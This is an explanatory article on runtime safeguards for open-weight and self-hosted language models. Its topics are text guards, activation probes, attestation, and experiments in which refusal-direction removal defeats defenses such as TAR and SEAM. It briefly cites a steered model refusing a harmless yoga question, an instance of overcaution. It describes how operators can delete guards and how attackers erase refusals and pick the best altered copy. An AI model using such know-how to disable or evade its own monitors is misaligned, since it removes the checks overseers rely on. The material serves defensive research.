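# Tampering with and bypassing runtime guard layers in open-weight and self-hosted AI models

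## Guard layers and the people who can reach them

Guard layers are checks and interventions that act on a large language model while it is answering, whereas training shapes the model beforehand. A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, and a capable one can help a fraudster as well as a nurse. Developers therefore train their models to decline some requests, and companies that deploy models usually add software around them. Most deployments in use now have one filter on the user's message and another on the answer, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026). Some also have a detector that reads the model's internal activity.

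On a commercial service, one company often trains the model, runs the computers and maintains the checks. These roles can be split up with an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download and run its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that most such models are not strictly open source, since their developers do not release the training code and data. There are several options between a fully private model and a free download, such as a phone app or a paid programming interface. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that once a model is openly released, the developer can no longer withdraw it, or monitor and moderate its use.

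Those powers pass to the *operator*, whoever controls the machine and software on which the model runs. In a *self-hosted deployment*, the user or a third party, rather than the developer, controls the hardware. Examples include a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers to keep patient records on site, and a small firm that rents out access to somebody else's model.

### One request, step by step

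Suppose an insurer runs a downloaded model behind its customer chat. When a customer sends a message, the chat application first passes it to guard software such as NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes NeMo Guardrails as a layer between the application and the model that inspects each message before the model receives it and can let it through, alter it or reject it. On a company's own cluster, according to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the software runs as a separate service, and a configuration file lists the checks and their order. Some checks only match patterns, such as the format of an identity number. Others ask a language model a yes-or-no question about company policy, and that model may be the same one the software guards.

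The common tool for harmful requests is a *text guard*, a separate classifier that reads prompts or answers and flags harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks both. It treats controversial cases as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A text guard needs only the protected model's text, so an operator who changes models can usually keep the guard.

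A message that passes goes on to the serving engine, the program that loads the weights onto graphics processors and runs the model. vLLM is a major open-source example. The engine sends tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through the model's layers in order. At every layer each token has a list of numbers, called its *activations*. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, in which the list at the final layer has 4,096 numbers. No single number means much to a human reader, but together they encode a good deal about the text, apparently including whether it asks for something harmful.

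An *activation monitor* is a detector that reads activations, or features derived from them. It has to run inside the serving engine, where the activations are, or attach to it. vLLM does not expose activations by default, so Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a plug-in at IBM that does, described in *vLLM Hook v1*. A model-specific configuration file specifies which layers to monitor. The plug-in can copy activations out for analysis without affecting the model's answer, or it can change them during the computation. Changing them to push the output towards some behaviour is called *steering*. Ko and colleagues contrast this "in-model" guardrail with a "cascaded" one, in which a second model inspects the input and output text.

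The model itself may now decline the request. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights, so this step needs no separate program. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that much of a model's refusing depends on one pattern in its activations, the *refusal direction*. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found that declining an unsafe request and declining an incomplete one correspond to different directions with a core of shared features.

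If the model answers, another guard checks its output. Lenin and colleagues explain why checking the prompt alone is not enough. A conversation can escalate slowly over many turns, or a web page fetched by the system may contain instructions that the user never wrote. An innocent question about pesticide toxicity can get an answer that drifts, several paragraphs in, towards how to make a poison. Many output guards check only finished answers, so the operator must either make customers wait or let them read the text before it has been checked.

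HaloGuard 2.0 avoids the choice by scoring the answer as it appears. After each token *t*, it computes a probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that the answer so far is unsafe, and it raises an alarm if *p<sub>t</sub>* reaches 0.975 once or 0.70 on two tokens in a row. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches gradual drift. An alarm on the opening words may cut off a legitimate chemistry lesson, while a late one leaves the harmful part on the customer's screen. After an alarm, the application can stop the text, replace the remainder or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

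### What a linear probe computes

The simplest activation monitor is a *linear probe*. Take the activations of one token at one layer and write them as a vector **h**. The probe consists of a second vector **w** of the same length and a single number *b*, and its output is

score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

The dot product **w** · **h** multiplies each activation by its counterpart in **w** and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the request. Engineers find **w** and *b* by running harmful and harmless examples through the model, recording the activations, and adjusting the probe until it gives high scores to the harmful examples. Training the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

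As a toy example with three activations instead of thousands, let **h** = (2, −1, 0.5), **w** = (0.8, 0.5, 1) and *b* = −1. The dot product is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6, adding *b* gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. The monitor flags this request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, so the operator can make the same probe stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold.

The choice of threshold affects two rates. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. If the operator raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 20 harmless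 requests a day, recall may fall to 70%, and 30 harmful requests get past instead of 10. A recall figure without its false-positive rate is close to meaningless, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The trade-off is especially hard in computer security because attackers' requests closely resemble defenders' everyday work, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out.

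Probes appeal to operators mainly because they add little computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that having a comparably capable language model check every exchange could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses numbers that the model has to compute anyway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also reuses such numbers to check answers during generation.

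A monitor must combine the scores of a prompt's many tokens. The obvious method is to average them, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that this keeps one token with an extreme score from getting a whole exchange flagged. But an average over a very long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues also designed probes that use the highest token score instead. Probes can also be nonlinear. Khatri and colleagues used a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% of the size of the model it monitors. Real systems also mix kinds of guard. In what Kramár and colleagues call a cascading classifier, a probe with two thresholds settles the clear cases at either end and passes the doubtful ones in between to a language model that reads the text.

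### Who can reach which layer

Safeguards can be grouped into three families for comparison. Refusal training is in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies it too. Text guards are separate programs that protect a model only where someone has installed them. *Internals-based enforcement* blocks, flags or steers a model's output based on its activations. The activations come from the weights, but the probe that reads them and the code that acts on the score are ordinary software on the operator's machine.

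An activation monitor depends on both the model's weights and the software that serves it, so anyone who can change either one can affect the monitor. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that a monitor's parameters fit the internal geometry of one checkpoint, or saved version of a model, whereas a text guard is easier to reuse on another.

Each safeguard may face four sorts of people, who differ in what they can get their hands on.

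| Person | Can read | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user, who can only send text | The answers; with a public model, also the activations of a private copy | The wording of the prompts | Nothing |
| Operator | Prompts, answers, weights, activations and guard settings | All software on the machine, and the weights | Every guard layer, and refusal by altering the weights |
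| Intruder on the operator's machine | Whatever the captured account can open, up to everything the operator can | Anything from one settings file to the whole system | Layers within the account's reach; with full administrator rights, all of them |
| Redistributor, who passes on altered weights | The original weights and the activations they produce, but no traffic on other people's machines | The weights and accompanying files, before others download them | Refusal, in the altered copies; not a text guard that a recipient runs |

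Khatri and colleagues state the outside user's problem formally. Let *M*(*p*) be the model's answer to a prompt *p*. The user looks for a prompt such that *H*(*M*(*p*)) = 1, meaning the answer is harmful, and *G*(*p*, *M*(*p*)) = 0, meaning the text guards flag nothing. An *adaptive attacker* is someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it. The usual measure of success is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful answer. This rate depends on the model as well as the guards, since the model may well refuse a request that the guards missed.

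Khatri and colleagues argue that monitoring a model's activations gives the defender an advantage because outside users cannot observe them. This is true when the weights are secret, but users of an open-weight model can download the same weights and examine the activations on their own hardware. Only the probe and its threshold remain hidden, provided the operator has not published them. Whether this preserves much of the advantage needs to be tested.

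A person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer is both its user and its operator. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe external filters as trivial for such a person to disable. Customers of a self-hosted service, by contrast, cannot see which checks the operator is actually running. *Attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about which code is running on it, addresses this problem.

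Intruders have different levels of access. On the platform that Red Hat documents, a person who can create configuration files and guard services within one project can set the guard's rules, and could have that permission without any control over the model's weights. If the model is public, its weights are hardly worth stealing, but the operator's private material is, including customers' messages and the monitor's parameters. If the model is private, theft of the weights is also serious. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones, potentially with none of the mitigations.

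The redistributor is easy to overlook because the harm happens on other people's machines. *Refusal removal* means altering a model so that it no longer declines requests, and is often called *abliteration* when it targets the refusal direction. *Tamper resistance* is how much effort someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard in this way. That effort only has to be made once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential misusers by their means, from ordinary users who never modify a model to groups with the resources of a developer, and treats what passes between these tiers as more important than any single tier. A skilled team strips the safeguards and re-releases the model, and people without that skill download it. Some recipients may be respectable operators who don't know the model has been altered. A text guard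 on their machines would still work as before, but a monitor fitted to the original weights might not.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a claim common in the field, that activation monitors can often be harder to bypass than text filters because they are coupled to the model's own computation. This is plausible for outside users, who have to work through the prompt, and researchers can test it. It hardly matters for an operator with access to the settings file. Whether checks on a model's internals are more robust than refusal training or text guards therefore depends on who is attacking. A low attack success rate among outside users is not evidence that a guard would withstand an operator. Nor does the ease with which an operator can delete a filter suggest that an outside user could bypass it through the prompt.

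## What control of the machine implies, and what attestation can restore

The access argument is that a check that runs as separate software constrains only people who cannot change that software. An operator who can edit the settings file doesn't need to fool a text guard. They can delete the line that calls it, and then even a guard with perfect recall catches nothing.

Casper and colleagues use this argument to set the scope of their paper on 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They include a safeguard only if it applies to open releases and users cannot trivially disable it. Filters for harmful outputs fail that test, so the paper leaves them out and covers topics such as curating training data, training models to resist tampering, and tracing modified copies. The exclusion is a judgement about where research on open models is needed. The paper still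 says that filters can be very valuable to release alongside a model, and it omits them partly because closed models use them too.

In the framework they wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues likewise say that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass add-on guards. A company that serves its own model can test the whole system, guards included, as customers will use it. With an open-weight model, nothing outside the weights is sure to be there, so Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights after further training.

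Whoever runs the software can "trivially" tamper with its guards. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve. People who lack these will probably use such a model through somebody else's service, and they cannot tamper with that service's guards, even though they are free to download the model.

### Probes and steering hooks

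The argument also applies to activation monitors, even though the signal they read comes from the model's own computation. The model computes its activations whether or not a probe reads them, so an operator can delete the probe and get the same answers without the check. Steering does change the computation, but deleting the steering hook restores the computation that the published weights specify. Often there is nothing to delete, because vLLM, for example, doesn't have the monitor unless the operator installs a plug-in.

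The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) distinguishes safeguards built into a model from "scaffolding", the external safeguards that a developer releases with it, and describes scaffolding as trivial to disable. Scaffolding includes tools that monitor prompts, answers, written reasoning or "internal cognition".

If a steering hook always adds the same vector at the same layer, the developer can build that addition into the model's parameters, which leaves no separate program to remove. The safeguard is then part of the model, like refusal training, and its strength depends on how hard it is to edit out.

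An operator can therefore switch off internals-based enforcement, just as they can a text guard. An outside user can switch off neither, and experiments are needed to determine which is harder to evade through the prompt. Someone who can alter the weights but not the serving software is in a different position. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern models while they run, that fine-tuning can remove the parts of a safeguard inside the model while platform controls remain in place.

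Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, including output filtering, rate limits and attestation, against adversaries with different roles and resources. Ansari rated 13 adequate against a user with few resources and three adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a deployer running the service with the resources of a state, Ansari rated none adequate and 17 inadequate. These ratings are one researcher's judgements about commercial services, not measurements, but the drop from user to deployer is consistent with the access argument.

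### What a removable guard still does

The sources that make the access argument also give reasons to use add-on guards anyway. Tse and colleagues say that these guards still prevent some accidents, deter people with little skill, and save other developers from building their safeguards from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute gave much the same reasons a year earlier.

The case for guards is strongest when the harm would be accidental. In a hospital that runs its own model, nobody with access to the settings has much reason to remove a guard that stops the model from giving a patient a dangerous dose. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on harmless medical text and weakens its refusals without noticing, a separate text guard still screens the answers. Ready-made guards also help small operators, few of whom could build a classifier themselves. Tse and colleagues cite Alibaba's release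 of Qwen3Guard with a technical report and benchmarks as an example of good practice.

Deterrence is less certain and depends a good deal on how the guard is packaged. If an application comes with its guard switched on, a user has to know about the guard and find the setting to turn it off. If the developer publishes the guard as a separate download, a user who downloads only the main model never encounters it. The framework also describes a skilled person uploading a copy with the guard removed, after which unskilled users do not need to bypass anything themselves.

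These replies all depend on an operator who is willing, or at least indifferent. They do little for a patient, customer or regulator who wants to know whether the guard is on. The developer can't tell them either, because copies can run on private systems that nobody outside monitors, as the UK AI Security Institute noted in July 2026, so any assurance has to come from the operator's own machine.

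### How a machine can prove what it is running

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system cannot read or alter what is inside. A remote customer cannot tell from isolation alone which program the enclave contains. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* how attestation provides that information.

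When the operator loads a program into the enclave, the platform computes a *measurement*, which is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The platform puts the measurement in a document and signs it with a key that the operator cannot access and whose certificate traces back to the hardware maker or cloud company. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value, which anyone can compute from published source code if the build is reproducible. The customer also sends a fresh random number for the enclave to include in the document, so that the operator cannot reuse an old one from when the guard was installed. The enclave can also include the current connection's encryption key, which ties the document to that session.

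Ordinary attestation shows the customer what the operator loaded, but an installed guard may never be called. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) stresses that such attestation guarantees nothing about what a device computes afterwards. A stronger version, *proof of execution*, also shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

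Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this idea to guard layers. Their threat is an operator who advertises a guard and then skips, misconfigures or modifies it. The operator runs a public wrapper program *f* in an enclave. The wrapper contains the guard, and every message to or from the operator's agent has to pass through it. The agent itself, with its private prompts, enters the enclave later as secret input, so the measurement does not reveal it. For a user's message *x* and the response *r*, the wrapper computes

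*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*),

and the platform signs a document containing both *d* and the measurement *m* of the wrapper. The user checks that the signature is valid, that *m* matches the published wrapper, and that *d* matches the conversation that took place. Because anyone can read the wrapper and see that it consults the guard before it releases a response, a match shows that the guard ran on this one.

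### The prototype and its costs

Jin and colleagues tried the design in March 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. They used GPT-5.1 as the underlying model and rented the enclave from Amazon Web Services. The two guards were Llama Guard 3, which checks text for harmful content, and Loki, which picks out factual claims in an answer and checks them through web searches.

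They first simulated cheating by changing a line of the guard's code in ten trials, one byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught every case. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, though none of the trials attacked the enclave itself.

The enclave slowed things down, as these average times from Jin and colleagues show:

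| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Generating the answer, same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Generating the answer, same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

The reported overhead averaged 34%, though times varied so much between requests that the percentages are rough. Producing the signed document took about another tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds, delays that a customer waiting for a chatbot would hardly notice.

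The hourly price of the machine rose from $0.0104 to $0.192, or 18.5 times, mainly because the whole guard program has to fit in the enclave's memory, which requires a larger machine. That ratio exaggerates the increase because the baseline is a very small server that doesn't run the language model. The difference is about 18 cents an hour.

### Which code ran, and whether it is any good

In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A user could therefore have valid proof that an answer passed the guard, even though the guard misses nearly half of unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

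Attestation proves a program's identity, "not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. A measurement is evidence of what a program does only after somebody has audited the source code and shown that it builds into the program with that measurement. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their own system, which relays messages between customers and model providers, to 851 lines so that people or coding agents can inspect it. In a pilot, one commercially available coding agent found eight of ten planted faults and another found all ten. Guard layers are harder to audit. The code that calls a classifier may be short, but the classifier can have billions of parameters, and an auditor has to test it to learn what it lets through.

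Publishing the guard also helps a dishonest operator, who can study it and look for harmful answers that pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers but can still show a valid proof. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might tamper with the guard, and they suggest limiting what the operator keeps private to prompts that cannot execute anything.

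The prototype has another gap, which matters more for activation monitors. It sent all its language-model calls, including those to Llama Guard 3, to outside services. The proof covers the code that made the call, but the user has to trust the service that answered. A text guard can work under that arrangement, but a probe needs activations, so the model it monitors must also run inside the protected area, which must include the graphics processor. The hardware for this exists, and *PAL\*M* (2026) describes attestation for large generative models that combines Intel's protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor that can attest to its own firmware and configuration.

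Secrecy is probably the harder problem. If the operator publishes a probe's vector and threshold so that users can verify them, an attacker who has downloaded the same model can test prompts against an exact copy of the monitor. If the operator loads them as secret input instead, the proof shows only that some probe ran, not which one. An auditor could examine the probe privately and vouch for its hash, but this would bring back the trusted third party that Jin and colleagues set out to avoid.

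### Operators who opt out

For Xie and colleagues, attestation gives customers a choice. An insurer, for example, can refuse to send text to any service that does not present the expected measurement, so operators who want the insurer's business must comply. An operator who opts out looks like any other unverified service and may lose some customers. Operators can still run the same weights outside the enclave, and a person who runs a model at home for private use has no customers who could require attestation.

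Device makers can go further because they control the device. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, present a system that lets only approved language models run on a vendor's hardware. The vendor trains a hidden signature into the activations of each layer of the approved model. Phone-type processors often have only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory by default, too little for a whole language model, so code in an enlarged enclave periodically copies in a few randomly chosen layers and looks for the signature. If it is missing, the enclave resets the device. Suppose an attacker has altered *t* of the model's *N* layers, and each round checks *k* of them. The chance of escaping detection for *r* rounds is

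*P* = [C(*N* − *t*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)]<sup>*r*</sup>,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 32 layers, four of them altered and four checked at a time, an attacker has a 57% chance of surviving one round but only about a 0.4% chance of surviving ten.

The calculation depends on the threat model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot manipulate the enclave and that the operating system is trustworthy. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a reseller of finished devices, but they are not reasonable for an operator who bought a general-purpose server, installed the operating system, and could in any case run the model on a different machine.

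Owning the hardware also makes physical attacks possible. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server and special equipment could extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's protections as well. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because its design never covered physical attacks, and Intel (2025) took the same position. However, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's current firmware checks for a related kind of memory tampering at start-up and reports in the attestation that it has done so.

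*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in closely guarded places, such as cloud data centres, resist these attacks better. Attestation is therefore most convincing when the operator rents a machine from a cloud company and has no physical access to it, and least convincing when the operator keeps the server on its own premises, as a hospital might to keep its records on site. In that case, the customer is relying on hardware held by the same operator it is supposed to check.

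### How ready these systems are

Ansari rates attestation of model inference as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs perhaps two or three years of integration. The large cloud companies already rent out enclaves, and Nvidia documents protected modes for its H100 and B200 processors. But as of May 2026, none of the four commercial model services Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attested inference through its standard API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

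*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, which will take more engineering work to close. The agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society. There is no common standard for verifying enclaves from different makers. Operators lack monitoring tools that respect the enclave's boundary, and they may not know how to investigate an incident when they can't look inside. For a small firm renting out an open-weight model, these are probably bigger obstacles than a 34% delay.

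Some methods don't need enclaves. A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove mathematically that a stated model produced an answer, without revealing the weights, but Ansari finds that for frontier models the extra computation is still orders of magnitude too great to be practical. Spot checks need far less computation. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which an outsider sends queries to a service with random sampling turned off, replays them on a trusted copy of the same open model, and measures how far the outputs diverge. It already works on unmodified services, and a small case study tried it on companies serving Llama 3.1 8B.

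Replay works only if the checker can also run the model, so open weights help. It would be good at exposing a swapped model, and might expose steering that alters every answer. A missing guard is harder to detect, because a guard that only blocks harmful requests leaves ordinary answers unchanged. The checker would have to send requests that should trigger the guard, and a dishonest operator who suspected an inspection could switch it on.

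### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Attestation would restrain an operator who does not want the guard if the model could not run without attestation. A developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to an enclave whose measurement includes the guard. Deleting the guard would change the measurement, so the enclave would not receive the key and the operator could not decrypt the weights. This would protect a probe as well as a text guard, if each ran inside the enclave with the model.

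*Tessera* (2026) describes a related design for small devices. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key and a value tied to the application so that only one device can recover the key. The device's private key is fused into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. A circuit between the memory and the AI accelerator decrypts the weights as they enter the accelerator, and a hardware firewall keeps the rest of the system from reading them.

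Stricter methods are conceivable. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes weights that run correctly only on a chip with a matching physical fingerprint, and weights burned permanently into silicon, which leaves no separate file to copy. A developer can also lock a model without special hardware by altering it so that it works only for someone with a secret key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that adapting such a model to a new task often breaks the lock and restores full access, and proposes a lock meant to survive updates. This is a serious problem for open models, which many people download in order to adapt.

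Tse and colleagues call encrypting the weights and holding the keys on the graphics processor conceptually promising, but say no one has yet shown it working at the scale of a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues discuss a more ambitious device, a sealed, tamper-resistant module that would store the weights and do all the computation, which they expect to be several years from production. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance able to withstand the best-equipped states would alone take 18 months to four years. Even a perfect module would not prevent someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

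Attestation is more useful for closed models than for open ones. Gekker and colleagues point out that a developer could run a proprietary model on a customer's own servers and still keep control of the weights. People value an open-weight model because they can inspect its activations, modify it and keep it working without the developer's permission. A model that ran only in approved enclaves would lose much of that value. Encryption can't protect weights that are already public in unencrypted form, because existing copies will still run on any machine with enough memory.

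## Experiments on safeguards trained into the weights

The access argument seems not to apply to refusal training, since removing it means changing the weights. Researchers can measure how much effort that takes by downloading the same weights and trying it.

### One direction, then several

Much of this work builds on the discovery of the refusal direction in 2024. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found such a direction in each of 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

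The researchers could also make the change permanent in the weights. The resulting model file runs on ordinary software, and the edit required no further training or examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench, a common set of harmful test requests, attack success against Qwen 7B rose from 7% to 79%. The altered Llama 2 7B reached 80% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request), but only 23% with it. Qwen's default prompt made no such difference.

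Later work found a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method and found several refusal directions that work independently of one another. They also found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Strengthening any of them made the model refuse more, and the side effect on harmless requests was nearly the same for each. Erasing the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests it had other reasons to decline, such as incomplete questions.

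The separate directions seem to affect the kind of refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), one direction pushed models towards saying they didn't know, and another towards saying the request was unsafe. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar split in Gemma-2-9B between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself. Erasing the component for one kind of refusal selectively reduced that kind.

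None of this makes refusal harder to remove. The original edit still works on many models, and an attacker needs only one direction that controls refusal. If several can each control it, a developer who protects one may leave the others exposed.

### How TAR and SEAM are meant to work

Ordinary refusal training shapes the model that the developer releases. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, also tries to shape the model an attacker would have after tampering with it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the method. At each training step, TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current model on harmful answers. It then measures how far the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked model will prefer refusals more. With θ for the weights and *A* for a simulated attack, TAR minimises

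*L*<sub>TAR</sub>(θ) = average over attacks *A* of *L*(*A*(θ)),

where *L* is low when the attacked model still refuses. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning follows a *gradient*, which gives the change in the weights that would raise the model's error fastest, and steps in the opposite direction. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, **g**<sub>h</sub>, with the gradient for ordinary tasks, **g**<sub>o</sub>, and trains the model to minimise

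cos(**g**<sub>h</sub>, **g**<sub>o</sub>) = **g**<sub>h</sub> · **g**<sub>o</sub> / (|**g**<sub>h</sub>| |**g**<sub>o</sub>|).

This number is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Near −1, each small step that improves the model's harmful answers makes it worse at everything else, so a model fine-tuned for fraud would no longer be able to write a good letter.

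Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. An attacker who removes refusals by editing the weights directly does not use gradient-based training and so may avoid the obstacles that either method creates.

### What refusal removal did to them

Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* in May 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and then removed refusals. The table gives attack success rates before and after removal on three sets of harmful requests.

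| Test set | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR gave much more, but before any tampering, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently altered versions of each model, and the scores after removal count a prompt as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. Someone who holds the weights can try many versions this way, but a redistributor normally uploads only one. A single version picked at random succeeded on 4% of BeaverTails prompts against SEAM and 5% against TAR, about the same as no attack. Testing the versions on other prompts first and keeping the best one raised the figure to 58%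 against SEAM, but only to 6% against TAR. On AdvBench, the version chosen this way succeeded on 84% of prompts against SEAM and 30% against TAR. TAR may therefore make it considerably harder for a redistributor to produce one altered file that works for everybody.

The TAR figures are uncertain, however, because two tables in the paper disagree. The main results put TAR at 33% on HarmBench after removal, but a second table gives 77% for what the paper describes as the same search over 96 versions. On AdvBench the two tables give 62% and 68%. The second HarmBench figure is easier to believe, because 20 random versions already reached 66%, and trying more versions can't lower the best score. A further experiment used a held-out part of BeaverTails and a different judge, the model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Removal succeeded on 99% of requests against the ordinary model and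 83% against TAR, a gap of 16 points, compared with 59 in the main HarmBench results.

TAR also made the model less capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the ordinary model scored 68%, the SEAM model 63% and the TAR model 47%. This loss may explain part of TAR's apparent resistance, because a model that has lost so much ability probably gives fewer useful answers of every kind, including harmful ones.

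Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning. Like TAR, it simulates an attacker during training, but this attacker removes refusals by editing the model. On Gemma 3 1B, the defence cut attack success after refusal removal from 93% to 49% for the ordinary model, from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. The ordinary model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the larger Llama model, adding the defence to TAR lowered attack success from 83% to 67% after refusal removal and from 50% to 43% after a fine-tuning attack. These are real gains, but an attacker who still succeeds on two requests in three has little reason to give up. Kuo and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal is not enough while the model still has the harmful knowledge.

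### Safety put in before refusal training

Another way to make refusal harder to remove is to add safety measures earlier, during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six versions of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, whose developers had used different combinations of safety measures during training: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful material, and adding examples of refusals. The study added four widely used models and an altered copy of each of the ten, then sent each of the 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

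The version that combined all the measures lost the least and still refused most harmful prompts after removal. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused the most harmful prompts before removal but answered many of them afterwards, so a developer who tested only the intact models would have picked it. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the combined recipe spreads safety across many features of the model, so that erasing one direction removes less of it.

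That explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence is limited. With 50 harmful prompts per system, each prompt accounts for two percentage points. The study also applied a single removal method with the same settings to every model. Qwen3 showed no loss, which could mean that its refusals are robust or that this edit missed them. An attacker would try other edits to find out.

The study also had models classify whether their own answers were refusals. Their classifications were unreliable, and more so after the models were altered. This suggests a weakness in the low-cost setup where an operator's guard software asks the protected model itself to check messages. If that model has been altered, the guard may be relying on its impaired judgment.

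### Side effects in ordinary work

People who share altered models tend to present them as the original minus the refusals. Scores on standard benchmarks lend this some support. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, removing the refusals lowered the ordinary Llama model's MMLU score only from 68% to 67%.

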